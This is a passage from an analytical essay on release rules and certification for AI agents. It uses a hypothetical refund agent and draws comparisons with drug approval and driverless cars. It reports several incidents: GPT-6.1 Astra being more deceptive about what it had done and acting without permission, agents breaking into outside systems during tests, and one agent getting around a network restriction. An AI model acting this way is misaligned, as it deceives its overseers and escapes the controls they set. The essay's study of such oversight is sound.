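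His cost figures for repeated testing also vary widely. He warns that 50 scenarios with 100 runs each could cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 a run, but his own 7,605 runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each. A refund conversation probably costs closer to 3 cents, so the shop may not need to economise much. For routine checks, he recommends at most 30 runs per scenario. That number is meant to detect a fall of 15 percentage points or more and would be of no use for a 1% limit.

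Two of Bhardwaj's other ways to save runs need care in a release rule. One compares "fingerprints" of how an agent works, such as which tools it uses and how many steps it takes. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected changes 86% of the time where pass/fail results detected none. They could alert the shop that its supplier has altered the model, but a change in tool use isn't an unauthorised refund, so it can't support or refute the 1% claim. The other starts the running total with credit from earlier tests. That is safe only if the agent has hardly changed since those tests, and after an update the shop doesn't yet know how much it has changed.

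### Gates based on pass^k

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes that companies base releases on pass^k, with three to five runs of each case. For rules on safety, authority, and when an agent must hold back for lack of evidence, every case has to pass every run. For ordinary quality, a lower share, such as 95%, is enough.

The refund agent, with its pass^5 of 96.9%, fails if the shop classes unauthorised refunds as a matter of authority and passes if it classes them as a matter of quality. The shop therefore has to choose the classification before testing.

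In Song, a run that the grader can't judge counts as a failure under a safety rule, but under a quality rule the tester leaves it out and reports it separately. If the shop counted its crashed runs as failures, its score under the safety rule would drop to 186 out of 200 scenarios, or 93%.

Requiring a 100% pass rate is the same as blocking on any failure, so it is also less strict when there are few runs. In Song's main example, an agent approves product reviews for publication, and only 20 cases, run five times each, test that it doesn't approve reviews containing personal data.

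Song's example, which uses numbers made up to illustrate the method, shows why a safety rule needs its own limit. A change to the agent's instructions raises its overall score from 91% to 93.5%, but the agent now approves three reviews that contain personal data. The separate limit blocks this release, which a rule based on the overall score would have allowed. Song also sets a limit on needless refusals and referrals, so that an agent can't pass by sending every case to a person.

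### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A similar conflict between caution and usefulness arose at OpenAI. On 28 September 2026, the company announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company had planned to release it in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done.

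According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Astra 6.1 was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about going ahead without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Either problem would have made it fail a "no worse than the previous version" rule.

But GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to "laziness", which means giving up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. A rule that averaged the two qualities might have allowed the model's release. The refund agent faces the same trade-off, since an agent that asks an employee before every refund never exceeds its authority but saves the shop little work.

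OpenAI had fixed part of this rule in advance when it promised, after the GPT-4o update, to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. But Jain's statement included no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had set one before it saw the results. According to thezvi, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model.

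### Developers' own release policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has more explicit rules for dangerous capabilities. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in any category, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development. The framework sets these requirements in advance, but someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. The categories don't include the everyday deception and overstepping that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

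The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may also adjust the requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall level of risk doesn't rise. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision.

In late September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to write a safety case before they start reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on their most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system, so OpenAI's proposal applies them earlier. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto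 the training run. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

Letting more reviewers veto a release reduces false passes but increases false blocks. Suppose each of three reviewers would overlook an unsafe run 30% of the time and wrongly veto a safe one 10% of the time. If they judged independently, all three would overlook an unsafe run 2.7% of the time, and at least one would veto a safe run 27% of the time. In practice they would read the same document and work for the same company, so they would probably make many of the same mistakes. The proposal specifies who decides and when, but not how convincing the argument must be.

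According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company accepts that this slows its releases.

Its rule for alerts gives staff 30 minutes to establish that an alarm is false when monitoring suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An undecided case therefore leads to a pause, whereas AgentAssay would refer it to a person without specifying a default. Pausing by default makes sense when a pause causes little disruption and an intrusion could spread within hours.

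By December, OpenAI was proposing limits for the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Developers would agree on capability levels in advance and prove that their safeguards were adequate before exceeding each one. The main measure, used alongside other evaluations, would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the agreed limit. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce it.

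METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how developers' early safety policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards proved insufficient. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

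A close competitor makes a pause more expensive (*B*) and may reduce the harm that the pause prevents (*L*), if the competitor would release an equally dangerous model anyway. But the competitor can reason in the same way, and then neither company pauses. A condition that depends on a competitor's progress is also hard to check beforehand, because the developer has to judge its own lead when a pause would be most expensive.

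### A written rule for the refund agent

Before testing its next version, the shop could write down a rule like this:

- Draw 913 new scenarios at random and run each once. Issue the certificate only if no more than four end in an unauthorised refund.
- Block the release if any refund goes to the wrong person.
- Block it if the upper confidence bound on wrongly refused refunds is above 5%, so that the agent can't pass by refusing everyone.
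- After a crash that the logs trace to the test equipment, repair the equipment and repeat the run. Count any result that is still missing as a failure.
- If the agent fails, test the repaired version on new scenarios.
- Name the one person who may release the agent despite a failed test, and print that person's reasons next to the result.

An agent with a true failure rate of 0.2% would meet the first condition 96% of the time, and an agent with a rate of 1% would meet it no more than 5% of the time. An agent with a rate of 0.5% would miss the condition about half the time, even though it is safe enough for the claim. If the shop expects its agent's rate to be closer to 0.5% than to 0.2%, it should plan a larger test now, because it can't extend this one after seeing a fifth failure.

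## Weighing delay against the risk of releasing too early

A larger test would block fewer good agents, but it would take longer. Until the agent goes live, the shop has to pay employees to answer its customers, which costs $20,000 a month in the earlier example. The delay also hurts other people, whose losses don't appear in the shop's accounts.

### Who pays for a delay

While release is delayed, a customer who writes at midnight has to wait until morning for a refund that the agent could have paid within a minute. If the employees make more unauthorised refunds than the agent would, the delay also lets those extra refunds continue. The agent's supplier loses revenue, and perhaps the contract if a competitor is ready sooner.

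A delay also holds up any repairs in the same release. If version 2.0 of a shop's AI system sometimes pays a refund twice, blocking version 2.1, which fixes the fault, leaves it in service. The shop could release the repair separately, as long as it tests the result. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's users went without a model that was less likely to give up on difficult tasks.

Delay does far more harm when the existing system kills people. The National Academies cite an estimate that traffic deaths cost American society $498 billion in 2021, or about $1.4 billion a day. The Gray Center (2025), a research centre at George Mason University, argues that deploying driverless cars faster would reduce deaths, injuries and congestion, and that slow approval has held back their development in many countries.

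Most people harmed by a delay never find out. Someone injured by a driverless car knows what caused the injury, but someone hurt in an ordinary crash seldom learns that a driverless car whose release was delayed might have prevented it. This gives a regulator a reason to be too cautious, while a developer that loses revenue with every week of delay has a reason to release too early.

### The value of another month of testing

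Suppose a much bigger product than the refund agent has passed its tests, but 2.3% of the systems that pass are still unsafe, as in the earlier example. Releasing an unsafe one would cost $500 million. Another month of testing would cost $5 million in delay and catch half of the unsafe systems.

Releasing now carries an expected loss of 2.3% × $500 million = $11.5 million. The extra month would halve this, saving $5.75 million at a cost of $5 million, so the delay is just worthwhile. If the system passes again, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 1.2%. A second month would then save only about $2.9 million, less than the $5 million it would cost, so the developer should release.

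In general, if *q* is the chance that the system is unsafe, *d* the share of unsafe systems that the extra testing catches, *L* the loss from an unsafe release and *C* the cost of the delay, the testing is worth it when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *C*

With these figures, the developer should keep testing as long as *q* is above 2%. The answer changes quickly with the inputs:

| What changes | Saving from the first extra month | Months worth paying for |
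|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5.75 million | 1 |
| An unsafe release costs $250 million | $2.9 million | 0 |
| An unsafe release costs $5 billion | $57.5 million | 4 |
| A month's delay costs $1 million | $5.75 million | 3 |
| Each month catches 30% of unsafe systems | $3.45 million | 0 |
| 10% of systems are unsafe | $25 million | 3 |

The table is calculated as if each month of testing catches the same share of the remaining unsafe systems. That is optimistic, because the faults missed in the first month are probably the ones this kind of test is bad at finding, so a second month with the same scenarios might catch almost none of them.

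The calculation also assumes that the extra tests never fail a safe system. If they wrongly failed 5% of safe systems, and each false alarm took three months to clear up, the false alarms would cost about $0.73 million on average, offsetting nearly all of the $0.75 million gain from the first month.

The result also depends on whose losses count. If the developer would have to pay only $100 million of the $500 million, the extra month saves it $1.15 million, so it will prefer to release at once. If users lose $3 million for each month without the product, the full cost of the delay is $8 million, and the extra month isn't worth it for society either.

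Whether a second test is worthwhile for the refund shop depends mainly on how long it takes. An unsafe agent that nobody notices for six months costs the shop $360,000, and a second test that catches half of the unsafe agents saves about $4,100 on average. A month's delay costs $20,000, so the shop shouldn't wait that long. But the test's 913 conversations cost $27 at 3 cents each, and if the shop can run and grade them in a day, the delay costs only about $670.

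### RAND's case against waiting

In their 2017 RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars. They compared three release standards, which would allow sales once the cars are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates road deaths in each year with and without driverless cars. The user chooses how quickly people adopt driverless cars, how safe the cars are at first and how fast they improve, whether older cars can receive the improvements, how much more people drive, and how safe other cars become. The model doesn't predict any of these inputs.

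RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 futures that Kalra and Groves examined:

| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars do 80% of all driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The 10% standard saved more lives than the stricter ones over 30 years in every future the report examined, and over 15 years in nearly all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes the report as saying the long-term difference was often more than half a million lives.

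The early cars contribute little to this total. At 37,000 deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and do 1% of the driving prevent about 37 deaths, while cars that are 90% safer and do 80% of the driving prevent more than 26,000. The case for early release therefore depends on whether selling mediocre cars in 2020 makes good cars common sooner.

RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and says he had no influence on the report.

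### Testing RAND's assumptions

RAND expects wider use to speed up improvement because the cars' software learns from the miles they drive. But Scanlon, in a paper on assessing vehicle safety technologies, notes that fundamental improvements tend to slow down once a technology is on the market. He gives the example of early airbags, which sometimes endangered the people they were supposed to protect. Software is easier to update than an airbag, but developers can also improve it without selling cars to the public. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on real roads and more than 10 billion in simulation.

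Waymo's later record makes the 10% standard look less necessary. Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) reports Waymo's own claim of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. If this is right, Waymo met RAND's strictest standard, at least for serious injuries, without first selling millions of people a car only slightly safer than human drivers. It did so while running a growing taxi service in selected cities, so its record still supports learning from real use.

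RAND's comparison also depends on knowing when the cars are 10% safer. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to measure this, and her earlier work with Susan Paddock had shown why road testing alone would take so long. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, warns that it is unfair to compare new robotaxis on good roads with a human average that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. He adds that it can take years of service to learn whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths.

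Even a correct average can hide a result the public would reject. Koopman imagines driverless cars cutting American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, with every victim a child hit on a school crossing by a car running a red light. He uses this example, which he doesn't expect to happen, to argue that a car must meet several separate limits, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group. He agrees with RAND that a car doesn't need to be much safer than human drivers on average, so long as it meets the other limits.

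The third assumption is that an early disaster wouldn't set back the whole field. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. In a survey cited by the Progressive Policy Institute, only 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, and 61% said they would be afraid to ride in one.

Accidents have not stopped the autonomous vehicle industry so far. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes a widespread safety debate after high-profile incidents, including one involving the robotaxi company Cruise. Waymo had nevertheless opened its service to the public in 10 American cities by early 2026.

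*The Enemy of Good* suggests a standard somewhere between barely better and nearly perfect, but doesn't specify exactly where. The suggestion is based on a judgement about how many mistakes the public will tolerate from machines, rather than on the report's death counts, which favour the 10% standard in the long term in every case.

### Error rates in drug approval

Drug regulators face the same choice, and patients waiting for a treatment may die before it arrives. A trial can lead a regulator to approve a drug that doesn't work (a Type I error) or to reject one that does (a Type II error). The conventional significance threshold of 2.5% means a useless drug has at most a one-in-forty chance of passing the trial, whatever disease it is for.

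Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, looked for the trial design and approval threshold that would minimise expected harm to patients. They weighted the two errors using data on how much illness and death each disease causes in the United States. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective therapy in their analysis, the abstract reports a best threshold of 27.9%, which would let through more than one useless drug in four. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was stricter than 2.5%.

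The difference follows from how much harm each error does, as in the B/(B + L) rule for blocking a release. A patient with pancreatic cancer loses far more if a working drug is late than if a drug turns out to be useless. Someone with a milder disease and other treatments available has more to lose from a bad drug.

*Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* suggests that patients with serious, fast-moving illnesses may accept a smaller trial and more uncertainty to get a device earlier, while those with milder or chronic conditions may prefer to wait.

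Regulators have not fully adopted this approach. The FDA has drafted guidance on Bayesian methods in drug trials, which could let a trial's success criterion reflect more than a single fixed error rate. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes with some disappointment that the draft's first proposed method for setting that criterion is to keep the Type I error rate at a chosen level.

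Experimental drugs are an imperfect analogy for AI. A patient who takes an experimental drug bears both the risk of the drug and the risk of going without it, but a pedestrian hit by a driverless car may never have wanted to use one. A certifier who accepts more errors because the benefits are urgent should check that the people who would benefit are also the ones taking the risk.

### Releasing in stages

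Instead of releasing a system to everyone or to nobody, developers can release it in stages. Starting with a small group reduces the damage an unsafe system would do and reveals problems that tests missed. In testimony published by RAND (2018), one of its researchers recommended expanding the use of driverless cars gradually, as they met increasingly strict safety criteria.

In the $500 million example, the developer could release the system to 10% of users for a month. The other users would still have to wait, which would cost $4.5 million. Suppose an unsafe system would do 10% of its damage in that month, and real use would reveal 80% of unsafe systems in time to withdraw them.

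| Option | Cost of delay | Expected loss from an unsafe release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | None | $11.5 million | $11.5 million |
| Test for another month | $5 million | $5.75 million | $10.75 million |
| Release to 10% for a month | $4.5 million | $3.2 million | $7.7 million |
| Release to 10%, but the first stage can do the full damage | $4.5 million | $11.5 million | $16 million |

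The third option has the lowest total cost mainly because real use reveals more unsafe systems than the tests do. If real use revealed only half of the unsafe systems, the total would be about $10.8 million, slightly more than for another month of testing.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes a similar exchange, in which a company could release a car with less certainty about its safety than traditional methods require. In return, the company would have to test as much as is practical, engineer the car carefully, and commit to measuring safety in service and acting on the results. The exchange only works if the company does act when the results are bad.

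### How a clean record justifies wider use

Aviation may already work this way, without anyone having written down the arithmetic. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, point out that flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million. No certifier could use that few test flights to predict a lifetime without accidents. But only a few aircraft fly at first, so the certifier needs confidence for only the first six months, perhaps. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months and a larger fleet.

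Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how far each stage can go. Let *P* be the tester's initial confidence that the system can never cause a certain accident. The system has now completed *T* independent runs without one, and the tester wants to know the chance of *kT* more. If the system does have a fault, let *x* be the chance that it would have passed the first *T* runs anyway. It would pass the next *kT* with probability *xᵏ*, so the chance of another clean period is

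[*P* + (1 − *P*)*xᵏ⁺¹*] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

Nobody knows *x*, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. This worst value lies somewhere in the middle, because a very unreliable system would have failed already and a very reliable one would probably pass again. To be 95% confident of another clean period, the tester needs:

| Length of the next period | Initial confidence needed |
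|---|---|
| One fifth of the past record | 50% |
| The same as the past record | 82% |
| 5 times the past record | 92% |
| 10 times the past record | 93% |
| 100 times the past record | 95% |

The last row shows that a short record adds almost nothing to a long forecast. For shorter steps, the record does real work.

This method could suit the more serious failure of paying a stranger, but not the shop's 1% claim, which allows some unauthorised refunds. Suppose the payment tool can refund only the card that the customer used, and after checking its code the shop is 92% sure that it can never pay anyone else. Once the tool has handled 1,000 conversations without paying the wrong person, the shop can be 95% confident that the next 5,000 will be free of that error too. If they are, the shop has a record of 6,000 and can allow 30,000 more, then 180,000. This depends on the shop's initial 92%,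 which leaves up to an 8% chance that a customer eventually discovers a fault in the tool.

When the fleet is growing, an accident-free record justifies a shorter further period of driving. With a constant number of cars and *k* = 5, two accident-free months justify another ten. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate from the start, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. The fleet then reaches six times the total distance in only √6, or about 2.45, times as long, so an accident-free first year justifies roughly another year and a half.

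A sudden expansion can use up the margin. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company could look ahead 7.2 years after five clean years. Opening a second, identical factory would cut this to 5.8 years, because the larger fleet would cover the permitted distance sooner. A company that wants a longer margin can expand in smaller steps.

### Where staged release fails

Even a careful staged release is open to some objections. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the summary of a safety talk, argues that using a lack of accidents to justify further road testing exposes the public to undue risk, even if the tester initially believes the system is probably perfect. The talk proposes basing expansion on the strength of the safety case instead of the accident record alone. The shop's reasons for trusting its payment tool would then need fresh scrutiny before every stage, even if nothing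 had gone wrong.

A single accident can also end the process, because in Bishop and colleagues' basic method it destroys all confidence that the system can't fail. They consider this reasonable early on, when an acceptably safe car should have no serious accidents, but note that any large fleet will eventually have one. Their method doesn't yet cover that case.

A clean record also doesn't automatically carry over to a changed system or a new setting. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that every software update or change in the surroundings can invalidate earlier experience. Bishop and colleagues add that a record from summer driving provides little evidence about winter driving, and that one test car can't sample every region where a fleet will operate.

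Tests from an old setting can still add some confidence when a system moves to a new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a car moving to a setting that is probably no more dangerous. There, 200 clean tests in the new setting give 84.4% confidence that the car is safe enough. Adding 1,000 clean tests from the old setting raises this to about 89.9%, and further old tests hardly help. The old tests help only because the new setting is probably no more dangerous. If the shop opens the agent to everyone instead of just regular customers, the newcomers may include more people trying to trick it, so the shop can't count its old record in the same way.

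If the harm is irreversible, a small first stage may do as much damage as a full release. One leaked customer database is enough, which is why the last option in the earlier table was the worst. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, carries the same risk because even a small first group can pass on copies. The developer could instead offer the model through its own servers first and treat publication as a separate, final decision.

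Harms that surface slowly are harder to manage because the early record looks clean even when they are occurring. If the shop doubles the number of conversations every week but discovers wrong payments only in an audit eight weeks later, it will be handling 256 times as many conversations by the time it sees the first results. Each stage should last at least as long as the harm takes to appear. For emotional dependence on a chatbot, that could be months or years, and few developers would wait that long.

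### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. A month after discovering that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for the deployment of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

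The direct cost to OpenAI is hard to estimate from outside. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after lifting the hold on the large run. Press reports, some based on unnamed sources, put its annualised revenue at over $40 billion in mid-August and nearly $70 billion in late September. A pause in training doesn't interrupt sales of existing models, so any loss would come later, through a weaker or delayed successor.

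The safety results were mixed at best. On 20 September, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. A second escape doesn't prove that the August pause was useless, since nobody knows what would have happened without it. But in the earlier formula, a pause that catches no faults has a *d* of zero, and *d* can't be inferred from the pause's length alone. OpenAI set no fixed length for the September pause and said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

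## Why developers may avoid hard tests, and how to counter it

Another month of testing, or a pause in training, protects users only if the tests can find the faults. A developer that chooses its own tests largely decides how likely they are to find faults, and each one found may delay its release.

### The cost of a hard scenario

Under the shop's written rule, the agent passes if it makes no more than four unauthorised refunds in 913 random conversations. Suppose an employee proposes extra scenarios in which customers try to trick the agent, and the agent falls for the trick in 20% of them. The shop should report these results separately from the random sample, but assume for simplicity that failures in both count towards the same limit. Passing a hard scenario then doesn't help the agent meet the limit, while failing one uses up one of its four allowed failures.

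The table shows how often an agent with a 0.2% failure rate in ordinary conversations would still pass, under this rule and under a stricter one that allows no failures in 299 conversations:

| Hard scenarios added | Up to four failures in 913 | No failures in 299 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 55% |
| 1 | 95% | 44% |
| 5 | 85% | 18% |
| 10 | 67% | 6% |
| 20 | 29% | 0.6% |

The first hard scenario lowers the chance of passing by about 1.5 percentage points under the lenient rule and by 11 under the strict one. A strict rule therefore gives whoever chooses the scenarios a stronger reason to leave the hard ones out.

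The shop has some protection against this temptation because it pays for unauthorised refunds itself. A supplier that sells the agent to hundreds of shops collects the revenue, while its customers pay for the refunds. The supplier's staff may avoid hard tests without intending to deceive anyone. An engineer with a week to write 50 scenarios can easily choose only requests the agent ought to handle, and probably nobody will ask about the others.

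*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that developers design internal evaluations to confirm that a product is ready for launch, not to find as many failures as possible. The testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who tend to think of the failures that people like themselves would run into. In one incident the paper lists, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Such incidents show that testing missed something, but they don't show that anyone avoided a test.

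### Five ways to keep failures out of the results

A supplier that wants its agent to pass has several options:

- It can choose easy scenarios, with polite customers who ask for one thing at a time.
- It can make a weak effort to provoke failures. A simulated customer might ask once for a late refund and accept the refusal, where a real one would argue for twenty messages.
- It can stop testing after a pass, for instance as soon as the observed failure rate drops below 1%.
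- It can leave tests unreported. If the agent fails on one set of scenarios and passes on another, the supplier submits only the pass.
- It can keep the testing period short, so that slow harms never appear, nor do tricks that customers need weeks to discover.

A supplier can mislead a buyer by stopping testing early or leaving tests out, even if every result it reports is correct. Suppose an unsafe system passes a test 5% of the time. If the supplier runs the test three times, with new scenarios each time, and reports only the best result, it has a 14% chance of reporting a pass (1 − 0.95³). With ten attempts, the chance is 40%.

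### When an unsafe product is worth submitting

A developer that knows its product is unsafe can still gain by applying for a certificate. If the false-pass rate is *α*, a pass brings revenue *R*, and applying costs *C*, it will apply when

*αR* > *C*

Suppose applying for certification costs $2 million, passing brings in $100 million in revenue, and a system that should fail has a 5% chance of passing. The developer of such a system can expect $5 million in revenue from applying, and $3 million in profit. Applying is unprofitable only if the false-pass rate is below 2%. If the $2 million covers three attempts, the rate for each attempt has to be below about 0.7%.

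Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, built a theory on this comparison. A regulator announces its standard of evidence, and a company that knows how good its product is then decides whether to pay for a trial. In their example, a drug trial costs $10 million and 5% of useless drugs pass. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million, so it does. If 20 useless drugs are then tested for every effective one, and 80% of the effective ones pass, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless.

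They also estimated what a company could expect from putting a placebo through three simplified versions of the US approval process, at a trial cost of $50 million:

| Evidence required | Chance of approval | Expected profit if approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | About zero | $450 million |
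| At least one success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

In the last row, a placebo gets two chances at a test that it passes 2.5% of the time. The FDA seldom accepts such weak evidence, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without.

These figures weaken the case for lenient thresholds in drug approval. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated a threshold of 27.9% for pancreatic cancer drugs. At that threshold, a company would profit on average from running a $50 million trial of a useless drug if approval was worth more than about $180 million. Bates and colleagues object to a similar proposal, with thresholds from 1% to 30%, because it doesn't consider how companies would respond to looser thresholds.

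AI tests are so cheap that their cost hardly deters suppliers from submitting systems that should fail. The refund test's 913 conversations cost $27. If a pass is worth $100 million and a failed attempt costs the supplier only that $27, applying is worthwhile unless the false-pass rate is below about one in four million. No affordable test comes close to that rate. Something else has to deter suppliers, such as an entry fee, a penalty for failing or liability for the harm. At a false-pass rate of 5%, these would have to total more than $5 million.

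### Developers that are unsure of their product

A supplier seldom knows for certain that its agent is unsafe. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, consider applicants that have only a private estimate. If these applicants care only about their average profit, the share of approved products that are unsafe can be as high as

*α*(*R* − *C*) / [(1 − *α*)*C*]

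With the same revenue and cost as before and a false-pass rate of 1%, this comes to about half. That rate would deter every developer that knew its product was unsafe. But if a safe product always passes, a developer that considered its product 98% likely to be unsafe could still expect to make about $1 million. Keeping the unsafe share below 5% would require a false-pass rate of about 0.1%.

This is the worst case, in which every applicant is only just willing to apply. The model also covers companies that apply less readily because they fear bad publicity or lawsuits.

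*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) lets applicants choose the size of the test as well. The paper proves that an applicant whose product is below the required standard will run the smallest trial allowed, because the product can pass only by luck, and a larger trial costs more and makes a lucky pass less likely. Similarly, if a refund agent must show an observed failure rate below 1%, one with a true rate of 1.5% passes 22% of the time with 100 runs but only 9% of the time with 960. A release rule therefore needs a minimum number of runs.

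But a strict standard can also deter developers of good products if their likely revenue is small compared with the cost of testing. Hossain and colleagues give the example of drugs for rare diseases. A small firm with a safe AI agent for village shops might decide not to apply for certification for the same reason.

### Rewards that grow with the evidence

Certification can be graded. Bates and colleagues propose that the profit a company may earn should depend on how strong its evidence is. The strength can be measured with an e-value, whose average is at most 1 if the product is unsafe. If the permitted profit is no more than the cost of applying times the e-value, an unsafe product is never worth submitting.

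The sequential test for the refund agent already contains such a measure. The shop starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.998/0.99 after each clean conversation and by 0.2 after each unauthorised refund. For an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1

so the score doesn't grow on average. For a worse agent it shrinks. An agent that never fails reaches a score of 20 after 373 conversations. A supplier that had paid $2 million to enter could then earn up to $40 million.

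*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the scheme to applicants that choose when to stop testing. If the reward comes at the end, an unsafe applicant can't profit on average as long as the score is an e-value whenever the applicant stops. The refund score meets this condition, so stopping after a lucky run of passes gives an unsafe applicant no advantage on average.

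The regulator can also grant rewards in stages, as in a staged release, with a limit on how much each stage may be worth. An unsafe agent's score has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10 and a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. If entry costs $2 million, the regulator could permit $10 million of profit at a score of 10 and another $20 million at 20. An unsafe agent would then collect, on average, no more than $10 million/10 + $20 million/20 = $2 million, which only covers its entry cost.

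However, these schemes assume that the supplier does not manipulate the test data. Bates and colleagues note that their model excludes hidden actions that affect the outcome, and writing easy scenarios is such an action. If the scenarios are easy enough, an unsafe agent could complete 373 conversations without a failure as easily as a safe one. The score is therefore meaningful only if someone other than the supplier chooses the scenarios.

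### Passing a checklist with two failing systems

A regulator with several requirements may want a rule that keeps out every AI provider that breaks them and still attracts every provider that meets them. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a rule is possible only if any random mixture of failing systems also counts as failing. A checklist typically doesn't have this property.

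Suppose the shop requires fewer than 1% unauthorised refunds and fewer than 5% wrongly refused ones:

| System | Unauthorised refunds | Wrongly refused refunds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous agent | 1.5% | 1% | Fails |
| Strict agent | 0.2% | 8% | Fails |
| Each conversation goes to one of the two at random | 0.85% | 4.5% | Passes |

The supplier has improved neither agent. The expected reward for the mixture is the average of the two agents' rewards, so any scheme that makes the mixture profitable also makes at least one of the failing agents profitable. Singh and colleagues suggest that a cautious regulator could treat such mixtures as failures, though it would then lose some providers that meet the requirements.

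The shop may accept the mixture, since its customers would get the average rates it asked for. But the supplier could use both agents in the test and only the generous one in service, which the shop would object to. This is another reason to name the exact system on the certificate.

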